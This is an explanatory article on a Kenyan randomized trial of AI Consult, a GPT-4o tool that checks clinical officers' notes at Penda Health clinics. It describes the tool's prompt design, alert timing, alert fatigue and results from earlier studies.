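# The Kenyan randomized trial of AI Consult, a generative AI support tool in primary care

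## What was tested, where and why

AI Consult is software that reads a clinician's notes while the patient is still in the clinic and warns of possible mistakes in diagnosis or treatment. It runs on GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI, inside the electronic records of Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the tool. Between April 22 and July 16, 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics in Nairobi and neighboring Kiambu county. The patients saw 103 clinicians, 52 with the tool and 51 without it. A panel of Kenyan family physicians gave better ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of the clinicians who had the tool. Independent reviewers traced no hospitalization or death to it and saw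 no other sign of harm. But the tool did not significantly change the main outcome, the share of patients whose treatment failed within 14 days (2.2% with AI Consult, 2.0% without).

Ambrose Agweyu, the first author, works at the KEMRI–Wellcome Trust Research Programme in Nairobi. His co-authors came from the same programme, the Kenyan research organization Keprecon, the University of Birmingham, Penda, and PATH, a global health nonprofit that sponsored the trial with money from the Gates Foundation. Two Penda authors who worked on the trial's methods hold stock options in the company, which gave them a stake in the result. After Penda had chosen OpenAI's model, OpenAI gave it computing credits and technical advice while it developed the tool. OpenAI had no part in the trial's design, analysis or reporting, and the three authors who ran the formal analysis work outside Penda.

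### Primary care in Kenya

Most Kenyans who fall ill first see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and a further year of supervised internship (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). They diagnose and prescribe on their own for patients of every age, often with no senior colleague to ask.

The arrangement follows from a shortage of doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Okoroafor, Kwesiga and colleagues (2022), in *Investing in the health workforce in Kenya*, counted 12,792 doctors and 25,400 registered clinical officers in Kenya in 2020. Linley (2024), in *Family Health Clinical Officers*, put the number of family physicians, who specialize in general practice, at roughly 200 for a population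 of over 54 million, or one for every 270,000 people.

Staff shortages are only part of the problem. *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018) estimates how many deaths in 137 low- and middle-income countries were due to poor care and how many to lack of care. For 61 conditions, the researchers compared the share of patients who die in each country with the share in 23 high-income countries, subtracted the deaths that public health measures could have prevented, and used household surveys to estimate how many of the remaining dead had used health services. Good care could have averted an estimated 8.6 million deaths in 2016, of which they attributed 5.0 million to poor care and 3.6 million to lack of care. In eastern sub-Saharan Africa, poor care accounted for 48.5% of such deaths. When the researchers used the best-performing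 middle-income countries as the comparison instead, the totals fell to 3.2 million deaths from poor care and 2.4 million from lack of care. These are model estimates that cover hospitals as well as clinics, and the researchers had to impute missing survey data.

Daniels, Yi Chang and colleagues (2024) measured this more directly in *The medical competence of health care providers in sub-Saharan Africa*. They used surveys in which an interviewer played out standard cases, such as a child with pneumonia or an adult with tuberculosis, to 16,127 health workers in 11 countries, 4,485 of them in Kenya. The health workers asked questions, received the findings, and named a diagnosis and a treatment. Kenya was in the best-performing group of countries, but even there the median provider managed only 40% of cases correctly. These tests measure the best care a provider can give, so care on a busy day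 is probably worse. Qualifications explained little of the variation, and a third of nurses scored above the average doctor in their own country. This makes help during the visit look more attractive than relying on longer training alone.

In MIT Solve's *Clinical Decision Support at Penda Health*, Penda gives two causes of poor care. Its clinicians regularly treat more than 300 conditions, from well-baby checks to road injuries, and a small clinic with few funds and an unsteady flow of patients has a financial incentive to over-diagnose and over-treat. On-screen advice may help clinicians handle the range of conditions, but it doesn't change the financial incentive.

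### Penda Health

Penda is a social enterprise founded in 2012. Korom and colleagues report that it runs 16 clinics, open 24 hours a day, with more than 100 clinical officers and over 1,000 visits a day. PATH's (2025) announcement of the trial described Penda's patients as middle- to low-income families. Private clinics like Penda's are a growing part of Kenyan health care. The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, citing government figures, reported that the country registered 739 new health facilities in 2025, most of them private medical centers.

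In other ways, Penda is unusual. It moved to electronic records in 2017, whereas Kenya's National Treasury (2025) reported in November 2025 that only 18% of public health facilities had end-to-end electronic systems. It has also spent years working on the quality of its care. In IFC's *The Business Case* (2024), a case study from the World Bank's private-sector arm, Penda reported that 40% of its care had once followed national recommendations, the same as the health ministry's estimate for the whole country, and that this had since risen to 90%.

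In *Primary care in Kenya* (2022), Korom and Kiptinness, two of Penda's clinical leaders, called Kenyan primary care the ideal setting for software that advises clinicians. They argued that specialists in rich countries already perform so well that advice adds little. By 2025 the same reasoning applied in part to Penda, whose officers worked with regular audits, peer review and feedback. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably left the tool less to improve than it would have had elsewhere.

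### Records, decision support and language models

An electronic medical record is the software in which a clinician types the patient's complaint, examination findings, diagnosis, and orders for tests and drugs. Clinical decision support is any software that uses such a record to give advice about the patient. A simple version warns the clinician if a new prescription conflicts with the patient's recorded allergies. Such software can't work with paper records, so the low figure for public facilities also limits where a tool like AI Consult could be used next.

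Penda introduced its first system of this kind, which followed fixed rules, in 2019 and 2020. Its designers wrote decision trees for common conditions, and the medical record displayed reminders as the clinician moved through them. Korom and colleagues credit the system, along with other quality-improvement work at the time, with most of the rise in guideline adherence. They say it covered particular guidelines well but helped little with history-taking or with diagnosing the many cases that no tree described. Agweyu and colleagues report similar problems in other poor countries, where rule-based tools were too rigid and required too much data entry to fit well into the working day.

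Developers instead train an LLM on very large amounts of text until it can continue and answer text of almost any kind. It can therefore read a note such as "girl, 3 years, cough four days, breathing fast" and reply that the note lacks a temperature and an oxygen reading, even though nobody wrote a rule for that note. But LLMs sometimes produce fluent statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Most of their training text also comes from rich countries, so a model may misjudge which diseases are common in Nairobi or recommend a test that the clinic does not have.

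### Why written cases could not settle the question

Researchers usually test medical LLMs on vignettes, short written cases that end with a question. The models do very well on African vignettes. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) gave 507 cases, written by Kenyan nurses from their own practice, to five models and 51 Kenyan medical graduates. More than half of the graduates had under a year's experience. Six family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. For agreement with medical guidelines, the graduates averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. For omission of critical information, where a higher score means fewer omissions, the graduates averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68.

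GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, was not among those five. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) included it in a similar test in Rwanda. Community health workers there supplied 5,609 questions, and experts rated the answers to a sample of 524. GPT-4o averaged 4.48 out of 5, and all five models in this test scored higher than the local doctors and nurses. Asking the questions in Kinyarwanda instead of English lowered the models' scores by only about 0.15 points.

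Some of the models' lead comes from how the tests work. In the Kenyan study, the doctors' typical answer was 100 words long, while the models' typical answers were 377 to 1,015 words, and a longer answer can cover more of the items on a grader's list. Mwaniki and colleagues also asked the doctors to reply as if advising a nurse, who would be expected to know the basics, but told the models to answer as a professor of primary health care. The graders may have guessed from the style which answers came from a machine, and pairs of graders often agreed only slightly on the scores. Mwaniki and colleagues warn against reading higher scores as better performance with real patients.

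A fairer vignette test would still leave the main question open. Whoever writes a vignette has already picked out the facts that matter. In a clinic, someone has to ask about the cough, listen to the chest and type in the findings, and the model has only what that person typed. The clinician must then read the advice while other patients wait, and accept it. The patient must buy the medicine and take it. Rutunda and colleagues give the clinician's response as a reason for doubt, since health workers who ignored good advice would cancel its benefit. Korom and colleagues call the gap between what models can do and what changes in care the "model-implementation gap".

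Only a trial with real patients tests every step from the tool's advice to the patient's outcome, and few such trials existed. When PATH launched this trial in March 2025, it counted three randomized trials that had rigorously evaluated AI decision tools anywhere in Africa. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) calls the PATH trial one of the first worldwide to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

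### Terms for reading the results

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. If Penda had instead offered AI Consult to any officer who wanted it, and the volunteers' patients had done better, the reason might have been that the volunteers were already more careful clinicians. When chance assigns the tool, both groups should have similar numbers of careful and careless officers, so a clear difference between the groups is evidence that the tool caused it.

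A cluster is a group that researchers randomize together. Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinical officers, so each cluster is one officer and all the patients that officer saw. They chose this design because officers can learn from the tool. An officer who is reminded on Monday to count a coughing child's breaths may also count them on Tuesday with the tool switched off, which would make it harder to compare patients seen with and without it. But patients of the same officer are all affected by that officer's habits, so ninety of them provide less information than ninety patients of ninety different officers. A cluster trial therefore needs more patients to reach the same precision than one that randomizes patients individually.

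The trial reports most of its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. If 20 of 100 patients return unwell without a tool, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 10 of 100 return unwell with it, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Dividing 0.11 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 0.44, and any ratio below 1 means fewer events with the tool. The risk here has halved, so the odds ratio somewhat exaggerates the change. When events are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. For example, a fall from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 gives an odds ratio of 0.495. An adjusted odds ratio also accounts for differences between clinicians and clinics. Without adjustment, the tool would look worse than it is if the officers who had it happened to work mostly in clinics where more patients return unwell.

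A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, the interval for its true rate of heads runs from about 26% to 88%, so we learn almost nothing about whether the coin is fair. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the interval narrows to between 57% and 63%, which is strong evidence that the coin is not fair. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. An interval from 0.6 to 0.9 lies wholly below 1, so researchers call the result statistically significant. An interval from 0.6 to 1.2 includes 1, so the result is not significant, but it doesn't prove that the tool does nothing, because the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a modest harm.

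The last distinction is between process measures, such as whether a clinician records a high blood pressure and prescribes a suitable drug, and patient outcomes, such as whether the patient later has a stroke. Process is far easier to study, because every visit produces a note that an expert can score, while only about 2 in 100 patients in this trial had a treatment failure. But process measures are only indirect evidence about health. A correct prescription doesn't help a patient who cannot afford the drug, and a patient with a cold will usually recover whatever the clinician writes down.

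## How AI Consult checks a visit

AI Consult runs inside Easy Clinic, the cloud-based medical record in which Penda's clinical officers type up each visit. Agweyu and colleagues list three components: the record software, which Penda and the vendor adapted together; a prompt, which is a set of written instructions for the model; and GPT-4o, which Penda uses through OpenAI's commercial online service. Penda did not further train the model. AI Consult differs from an ordinary chatbot in the wording of its prompt and in the software that controls when a note is sent to the model and how the reply appears on the screen.

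### One visit, field by field

An officer fills in the record roughly in the order of the visit: the complaint and vital signs, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis, and the medicines. AI Consult runs automatically. When the officer finishes typing in one of these fields and clicks elsewhere, the record system sends GPT-4o what the officer has written so far. The officer can keep working while AI Consult runs.

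Before the text leaves the clinic's system, the software removes names, contact details and national ID numbers. Free text is harder to clean because officers can type names into their notes, though Penda trains them not to. Penda and OpenAI ran a quality-improvement study from January to April 2025, just before the trial. Penda's data team later checked the notes from that study and found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000.

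GPT-4o's reply contains a color, a reason for the color and an action for the clinician to consider. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a ringing bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer can still leave the entry unchanged. If the officer changes it, the record sends the new version to GPT-4o, which returns a new color. Officers in the trial could also copy parts of the reply into their notes, so some of the wording that the trial's experts later rated may have come from the model.

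Korom and colleagues described several real visits from the quality-improvement study. In one, a mother brought in a child of two and a half who had vomited four times. The officer recorded the child's weight, pulse and temperature. Arm circumference, a quick check for malnutrition, was normal. The throat looked inflamed, so the officer ordered a blood count and a rapid test for streptococcus, a common bacterial cause of sore throats. The streptococcus test was negative. The blood count showed a hemoglobin of 9.9 g/dL and very small red cells, both signs of anemia. The officer entered a single diagnosis, acute bacterial tonsillitis.

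The check on the diagnosis field came back red because the blood count showed anemia and the diagnosis did not mention it. The alert suggested looking for a cause such as iron deficiency, and the officer added iron deficiency anemia and vomiting to the list of diagnoses. The tool is meant to catch this kind of slip, since the result was already on the screen and the officer, thinking about the throat, had missed it. But the alert did not question the diagnosis of tonsillitis, which is still in the final record. A negative streptococcus test is a reason to doubt a bacterial infection, though it doesn't rule out every kind. Each reply carries only one color, so an officer who has dealt with a red alert cannot assume that the rest of the entry is sound.

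In another visit, a 17-month-old had watery diarrhea, and the laboratory had found no parasites in the stool. The officer prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, a drug against certain bacteria and parasites. At the medicines field, AI Consult flagged the metronidazole as unnecessary with a red alert, and the officer removed it. Korom and colleagues picked these visits to show the tool working, so the visits are little evidence of how often it succeeds.

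### The prompt

Every check starts a new two-message conversation with GPT-4o. One message contains Penda's instructions, which differ between the five fields but are the same for every patient. The other contains the patient's data and grows as the visit goes on. The instructions for each field include a few invented cases, each with the reply Penda wanted. This technique, called few-shot prompting, lets the model pick up the pattern from the examples without further training. For each field, the table shows one yellow and one red case from the prompts that Korom and colleagues published.

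| Field | New in the message | Yellow example | Red example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint and vital signs | Age, sex, pregnancy if recorded, vital signs, complaint | Four-year-old with abdominal pain; no arm circumference recorded | Woman 34 weeks pregnant with headache, blurred vision and blood pressure of 170/110 |
| Clinical notes | History and examination | Lower abdominal pain for three days; nothing on urinary symptoms or periods | Four-year-old with severe headache and a temperature of 39 °C; no check for a stiff neck |
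| Tests | Tests ordered and their results | Sore throat and pale skin; throat test ordered but no blood count | Severe chest pain spreading to the left arm; only a stool test ordered |
| Diagnosis | The clinician's diagnosis | Appendicitis, plausible but not confirmed | Simple bladder infection, in a woman whose fever and flank pain point to the kidneys |
| Medicines | Prescriptions and referrals | Mild pneumonia in a five-year-old; antibiotic for three days, no advice on fever or fluids | Severe dehydration in a two-year-old; only paracetamol prescribed |

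The instructions also define the colors in general terms. For medicines, red covers unsafe or unnecessary drugs, wrong doses, and failure to give a treatment the patient clearly needs. Yellow covers acceptable drugs that are not the first choice, and products of doubtful value such as cough syrup. The diagnosis instructions call for red when a blood count shows anemia but the diagnosis leaves it out, so the alert about the vomiting child closely followed a case Penda had anticipated.

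Much of the rest of the model's instructions is local knowledge. They specify that the clinics are in Nairobi and staffed by clinical officers, and they rule out penalizing an officer for not ordering a test that only a hospital can do. They give fluid volumes for dehydrated children from World Health Organization guidelines. For urinary infections, they list the drugs that Kenya recommends first and exclude cotrimoxazole, a cheap antibiotic, because of its role in managing tuberculosis. One line explains that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, not a cephalosporin, a class of antibiotics with similar-sounding names. Another tells the model to consider local diseases without overestimating how likely tropical ones are. These instructions partly address the concern that a model trained mostly on text from rich countries will misjudge a Kenyan clinic, but only for the topics they cover. In a survey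 after the study, one officer still wanted Kenyan guidelines added, and named meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure as problem areas.

One of Penda's examples shows how the instructions produce an alert. A four-year-old boy comes in with a cough and difficulty breathing. His record includes a temperature of 38.0 °C, a pulse of 95, an oxygen saturation of 99%, a weight and a height. It has no respiratory rate and no blood pressure, which Penda doesn't routinely take in children. The desired reply is a red alert, because a child with a breathing complaint has no respiratory rate on file. The recommended action is to count his breaths and look for signs of distress, such as wheezing or skin drawing in between the ribs. Fast breathing is one of the main signs of pneumonia in a small child, so the missing rate could change the diagnosis.

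But the same instructions contradict themselves on this case. One rule classifies breathing complaints with no oxygen reading or no respiratory rate as yellow, while another classifies them as red, as does the boy's example. In a rule-based system, a programmer would have had to choose one rule. An LLM produces a color anyway, without an error message. With one rule and one example favoring red, the model will probably choose red, but a slightly different note might lead it to choose yellow, which the officer can ignore.

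These prompts come from the quality-improvement study. For the trial, Agweyu and colleagues describe a version-controlled prompt with the same elements (severity definitions, Kenyan guidelines, examples and a fixed output format). They say the tool in the earlier study was almost identical to theirs.

### The model's settings

Agweyu and colleagues report that AI Consult 2.0 ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The first visits cannot have used that release, because the trial began enrolling patients on April 22. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) dates the GPT-4o model in the quality-improvement study to August 2024. OpenAI updates its models under the same name, so the two studies probably tested somewhat different models with nearly the same interface.

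In the trial, the model ran at a "temperature" of 0.1. An LLM writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Before the draw, the software adjusts the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.1 raises each to the tenth power, which favors the likelier tokens more strongly.

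Suppose a note is borderline and the model gives "yellow" a probability of 60% and "red" 40%, so the odds of yellow are 1.5 to 1. A temperature of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the reply will be yellow about 98% of the time. Two officers who type the same note will nearly always get the same color, which suits a safety check and makes the tool easier to study. *AI Triage Prompt*, from a Turkish project that had GPT-4o sort emergency patients into red, yellow and green, gives reproducibility as the reason for a temperature of 0. But a low temperature does not make the model more accurate, and if red is the right answer for the borderline note, the officer will see it only about 2% of the time.

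The other two settings matter less. A "top-p" of 1.0 means that the software did not discard unlikely tokens before randomly choosing the next one. The limit of 1,024 tokens caps a reply at roughly 750 English words. The replies in Penda's examples are only a sentence or two long, so the limit mainly prevents excessively long answers.

The fixed output format in the published prompts puts the color before the reason. Since an LLM writes from start to finish, GPT-4o can no longer change the color when it begins the explanation. The officer reads the reason as the grounds for the alert, but the model wrote it afterwards to fit the color.

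### From reminders to automatic checks

AI Consult grew out of Penda's earlier rule-based reminders. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to national guidelines passed 90% within 12 months of the reminders' launch, but that figure applies only to care the guidelines cover. A decision tree for pneumonia doesn't help if the officer has mistaken the pneumonia for a cold. According to OpenAI, Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, realized after ChatGPT's release that an LLM could cover far more conditions and mistakes than the decision trees did.

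Penda launched the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. An officer who wanted advice clicked a button in the record, chose what the advice should cover (the documentation, the patient's management or the whole visit) and received written feedback. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when this version was in use (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*).

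Officers requested advice in only about 60% of visits, and they often did not follow it even when it was correct and practical. Clicking the button also interrupted their conversation with the patient. More fundamentally, officers will ask for advice when they are unsure, but they have no reason to ask when they have overlooked something, which is when a second look would help most.

Some officers never asked the tool for a check, so Penda rebuilt it. Version 2, which went live in January 2025 and is the version the trial tested, checks every visit automatically and interrupts only for a red alert. To automate the checks, Penda had to work out when to run them, how serious a problem should be before a pop-up appears, and how to get the answer back in time.

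### Choosing the moment

If the record sends a half-written note for checking, the reply will flag missing details that the officer was about to type. If it sends the note too late, the officer will already have acted.

Penda first considered running the checks when the patient moved to another room, such as the laboratory or the pharmacy. In testing, this was too late. The officer had usually explained the plan to the patient by then, and it was awkward to take it back because of a message on the screen. After several attempts, Penda settled on running the checks when the officer leaves a field, because the officer has finished a thought but often hasn't yet told the patient.

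Testing revealed a fault in this trigger. Replies take a few seconds, so a red alert about the vital signs could appear while the officer was typing the clinical notes. The officer had to click on the pop-up to acknowledge it, and the software treated that click as leaving the notes field. It then sent the unfinished notes to GPT-4o, which returned another red alert because they were incomplete. Acknowledging that alert could trigger yet another. The engineers changed the trigger so that acknowledging an alert no longer starts a check.

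The timing of alerts also depended on when officers typed their notes. Some officers were used to writing up visits afterwards, so a patient might already be collecting medicines when the officer entered the prescription and the alert arrived. Penda coached these officers to type during the visit and to wait for the check before moving on. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this was a major change of routine for some. A clinic that installed the same software without the coaching would probably benefit less.

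### Alert fatigue

People who receive many warnings, most of them unimportant, learn to dismiss them unread. Researchers call this alert fatigue. Each extra pop-up about a minor omission makes an officer more likely to dismiss a warning about a dangerous dose.

Penda managed the problem mainly by rewriting the prompt. Early versions gave red alerts for all sorts of gaps in the patient's history. These requests were reasonable enough, but officers would have had to write far longer notes than a busy clinic allows. Penda made the threshold more lenient, and the instructions for clinical notes now forbid a red alert for gaps such as a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat. But it added examples to make sure that missing vital signs would trigger red, because an officer can hardly choose tests or a diagnosis without them. Other false alarms emerged only once officers were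 using the tool with patients. OpenAI mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, and Korom and colleagues mention requests for tests that Penda's clinics could not do.

The first design of version 2 had only red pop-ups, so it couldn't raise a moderate concern without interrupting the officer. Penda added the yellow bell for these concerns. Officers who saw nothing on the screen also waited in case an alert was still coming, and they stopped waiting once the green tick was added to show that all was well.

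Officers could mark any reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share of thumbs down was about 13% in the first two weeks of the rollout, when Penda was still revising the prompts, and between 4% and 7% in each week after that. The drop is consistent with the revisions having helped, but officers rated only one reply in eight, and those who were tired of alerts may not have rated them.

Even after this work, the tool produced 155,450 replies in the quality-improvement study for officers who had access to it, or roughly seven or eight per visit. Penda also ran it silently for officers who did not have access, recording the alerts without showing them. In 45% to 50% of those officers' visits, the first check on at least one field came back red. If red marks a serious risk, then nearly half of visits began with a serious gap, the threshold was still too low, or both. In the trial, experts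 judged most red alerts to be safe and appropriate, though some of those alerts may still not have been worth an interruption.

One officer wrote in the survey that giving a single dose on the spot triggered a red alert for incomplete treatment. Another got red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A third complained that the tool kept changing its approach to a patient's treatment. This may happen because each check is a new conversation, and the message to GPT-4o does not include its earlier advice. The model can therefore recommend one treatment when the officer enters the diagnosis and a different one when the officer enters the medicines.

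### Speed over reasoning

Early in the rollout, Penda's staff sat in with officers at every clinic and found that the checks were slow. Testing had missed this because few people had used the tool at once. Now dozens of officers were sending notes at the same time, and replies took much longer. Advice that arrives after the officer has moved on is no better than advice triggered at the wrong moment, so Penda rewrote the code that handles the requests and brought the average wait to under three seconds.

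Penda chose the model with the same concern in mind. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Korom and colleagues accept that these models handle difficult medical questions better, but the extra steps take time, and Penda judged that officers would use a quick answer and ignore a slow one. Penda also had fewer models to choose from than it would have had a few months later, because o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 were not yet available at the time of the quality-improvement study.

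A drawback of using GPT-4o is that it gives a color straight away, whereas a reasoning model would first compare the note with the instructions. This hardly matters for a missing respiratory rate, but it may matter for a patient whose symptoms, test results and medicines are each unremarkable but do not fit together. OpenAI argues that model performance is no longer what limits tools like this one. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells models, but the view also matches Penda's experience with version 1, when officers often ignored correct advice. The prompts are in plain English and do not depend on GPT-4o, so Penda can switch to another model without rebuilding the tool.

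### What never reaches the model

GPT-4o receives only what someone has typed into the record for the current visit. The published lists of what each message contains include no notes from earlier visits, so if a child was treated for the same cough last week, the officer has to write that down for GPT-4o to receive it.

The tool can detect some gaps, because an empty field is visible in the text. It can also catch contradictions, such as the example in its instructions of "no fever" recorded next to a temperature of 40 °C. It cannot detect an entry that is plausible but wrong. If an officer writes that the chest is clear after a hurried examination, or without one, the model will check the diagnosis and the medicines against a clear chest, and it may well return green.

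During the quality-improvement study, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports, each about harm or possible harm to a patient. Penda's reviewers concluded that AI Consult could not have changed the outcome in three of them, because nobody had entered the crucial detail or because the patient had left before the care was complete. One of those three reports came from an officer with the tool, and two came from officers without it.

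## What earlier studies in the same clinics found

Two large studies of AI Consult at Penda were public before the trial's results appeared. A review of records from 2024, when officers still had to click a button for advice, found that the advice was usually sound and that officers usually left their notes unchanged. A quality-improvement study in early 2025 compared officers with and without the automatic version. Physicians found fewer errors in the notes of officers who had the tool, but those officers' patients did not report significantly better recoveries.

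### The 2024 record review

Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that officers' use of the button rose gradually, from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. To judge the quality of the advice, Agweyu and colleagues drew a random sample of visits from July to September 2024 in which an officer had asked for a "comprehensive consult", which gave several paragraphs on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. Penda recruited 30 practicing Kenyan doctors to review the 1,469 visits. For each visit, a doctor read the officer's first note, GPT-4o's reply and the final note. A second doctor independently scored about one record in ten.

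Reviewers had a safety concern about 547 of the first notes (37%), most often an unsuitable drug or a serious possible diagnosis that the officer had not considered. They judged the possible harm to be severe or life-threatening in 137 notes (9% of the total).

The advice agreed fully or mostly with local guidelines in 99% of visits. Reviewers found hallucinations in 50 replies (3.4%), and some of these errors came from misread abbreviations. GPT-4o interpreted "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters.

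Reviewers considered some of the advice in the reply harmful in 115 visits (7.8%). They rated the concern as major in 37 of these visits and minor in 78. This is compatible with the 99% figure, because a reply of several paragraphs can mostly follow the guidelines and still recommend one unsuitable drug. It is harder to reconcile with an earlier audit, described by Korom and colleagues, in which Penda's own quality team scored 99 replies and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, a random sample of 99 would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing no harmful ones. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards or looked at different kinds of request.

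Officers made no change in response to the advice in 917 visits (62%), a minor change in 358 and a major one in 194. In one visit that led to a major change, an officer saw a child with a cough and abdominal pain and recorded no bowel problem. The reply mentioned the child's long-standing soiling and suggested constipation as a cause. The officer then examined the child, added the diagnosis, and prescribed laxatives, a change of diet and a toilet routine.

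### Why harmful advice seemed to stick

Officers fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 visits, or 58%. Their changes reduced a risk in the first note in 118 visits, or 8.0% of the total. According to the paper's abstract, the risk was fully removed in all 118, but the results section lists 67 full and 51 partial removals. The researchers calculated that these 118 visits were only 22% of those in which the tool had given beneficial advice, and they call the adoption asymmetric because officers took up harmful advice at a higher rate than helpful advice. Helpful changes still outnumbered harmful ones because harmful advice was much rarer.

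Some of the asymmetry could come from a general habit of leaving notes alone, rather than from officers finding bad advice more convincing. When the researchers reviewed the major cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the officer's note. If the officer then changed nothing, the harmful advice stayed in the final record, whereas helpful advice counted as adopted only if the officer changed something. The researchers audited only the major cases, so we don't know how much of the asymmetry this explains. They also found that many of these cases were matters of judgment, and that a single reviewer had contributed 10 of the 37. Follow-up checks found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

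Obong’o and colleagues interviewed 42 Penda staff, mostly clinical officers, and the interviews help to explain why so much good advice went unused. Officers tended not to press the button when a case looked familiar, and the researchers suspect overconfidence. Some trusted the tool less because they had received advice to prescribe drugs that were not available in Kenya, or fluids for dehydration that differed from the national protocol. Slow internet connections discouraged others. The 1,469 replies cost $7.81 in total, or about half a cent each, so cost was not an obstacle.

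Officers gave 31% of the replies in that study a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 99.5% of those ratings were thumbs up. But in the record review, most replies led to no change in the notes. User approval is therefore weak evidence that a tool changes care, and this also applies to the 2025 officer survey.

The record review had no comparison group. Officers chose when to ask for advice and may have asked mainly about harder cases. Reviewers also could not tell whether an officer would have added a new diagnosis to the final note without the advice. The review covered the long, comprehensive consult, which made up only 15% of requests between February and September. Most officers preferred a one-paragraph summary.

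### Half the officers at each clinic

The 2025 quality-improvement study added the missing comparison group. Penda randomly assigned half the officers at each of its 15 Nairobi clinics to receive version 2 of the tool. After some officers left the company, 57 had it and 49 did not. The study ran from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Korom and colleagues treated the first month as an induction period and based their main results on visits from March 1 onward.

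AI Consult ran silently for the officers without access, in what Penda called shadow mode. This let Penda compare the alerts in the two groups.

The analysis included 20,589 visits to officers with the tool and 18,990 to officers without it. These add up to 39,579, but the paper's headline figure is 39,849. OpenAI gives the first number as 20,859 in its summary, which would produce the headline total, so 20,589 is probably a typo with two digits swapped. The difference is too small to affect the results.

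### Getting officers to act on alerts

Penda mainly tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check on at least one field came back red. For example, if an officer gets a red alert for leaving anemia out of the diagnosis, the field is left in red if the officer acknowledges the alert and moves on, but not if the officer adds anemia and the field turns green. In shadow mode, where officers never see the alerts, the same calculation shows how often they fix the problem on their own.

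At the start of the induction period, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were making almost no difference. This was partly because replies were slow and red alerts did not always appear. But Penda's staff also reviewed the alerts, found them generally good, and concluded that officers were often ignoring them. According to OpenAI, many officers did not yet know that red alerts were important.

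Penda responded with a campaign it called active deployment. At training sessions, clinical leaders reviewed real visits in which an officer had improved care by acting on a red alert. Each clinic had peer champions, high-performing officers who coached their colleagues every week. Penda also sent each officer with the tool their own left-in-red rate and showed which tenth of the group they ranked in. The rankings surprised many of them. Managers praised the officers and clinics that used the tool well.

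The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. With the tool, the officer at the 10th percentile, one of the best at clearing alerts, went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. The officers who were worst at clearing alerts improved at first but began leaving more visits in red again late in the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had stopped paying attention to the tool.

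A falling rate shows that officers cleared more alerts, but an officer who knows that managers are watching the number may type whatever clears a red alert. Korom and colleagues compared the colors with physicians' ratings of a sample of the notes. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits whose diagnosis was left in red, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. The corresponding figures were 68%, 54% and 34% for treatment, and 29%, 33% and 31% for the choice of tests. The colors therefore tracked quality for diagnosis and treatment but not for the choice of tests, and many diagnoses and treatments left in green still contained errors by the physicians' standard.

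Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to promote the tool's use in the trial, so officers there may have had less reason to respond to an alert than officers had during this study's campaign.

### Did officers learn from the alerts?

Korom and colleagues also tracked the share of visits that "started red", meaning that the first check of at least one field gave a red result. This share fell from 45% to 35% during the study among officers with the tool, but held steady in shadow mode. Officers cannot respond to an alert before it appears, so the drop suggests that they had begun to avoid the mistakes that trigger alerts.

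The share of first alerts also fell in the history fields, which come before most of the tool's advice. This is evidence against another explanation, that an early alert improves the rest of the visit. On that account, a red alert about a missing history leads to a better history, and then to a better diagnosis on the first attempt. In Park's *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics* (2025), Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, called the learning a surprise because the study had not set out to look for it.

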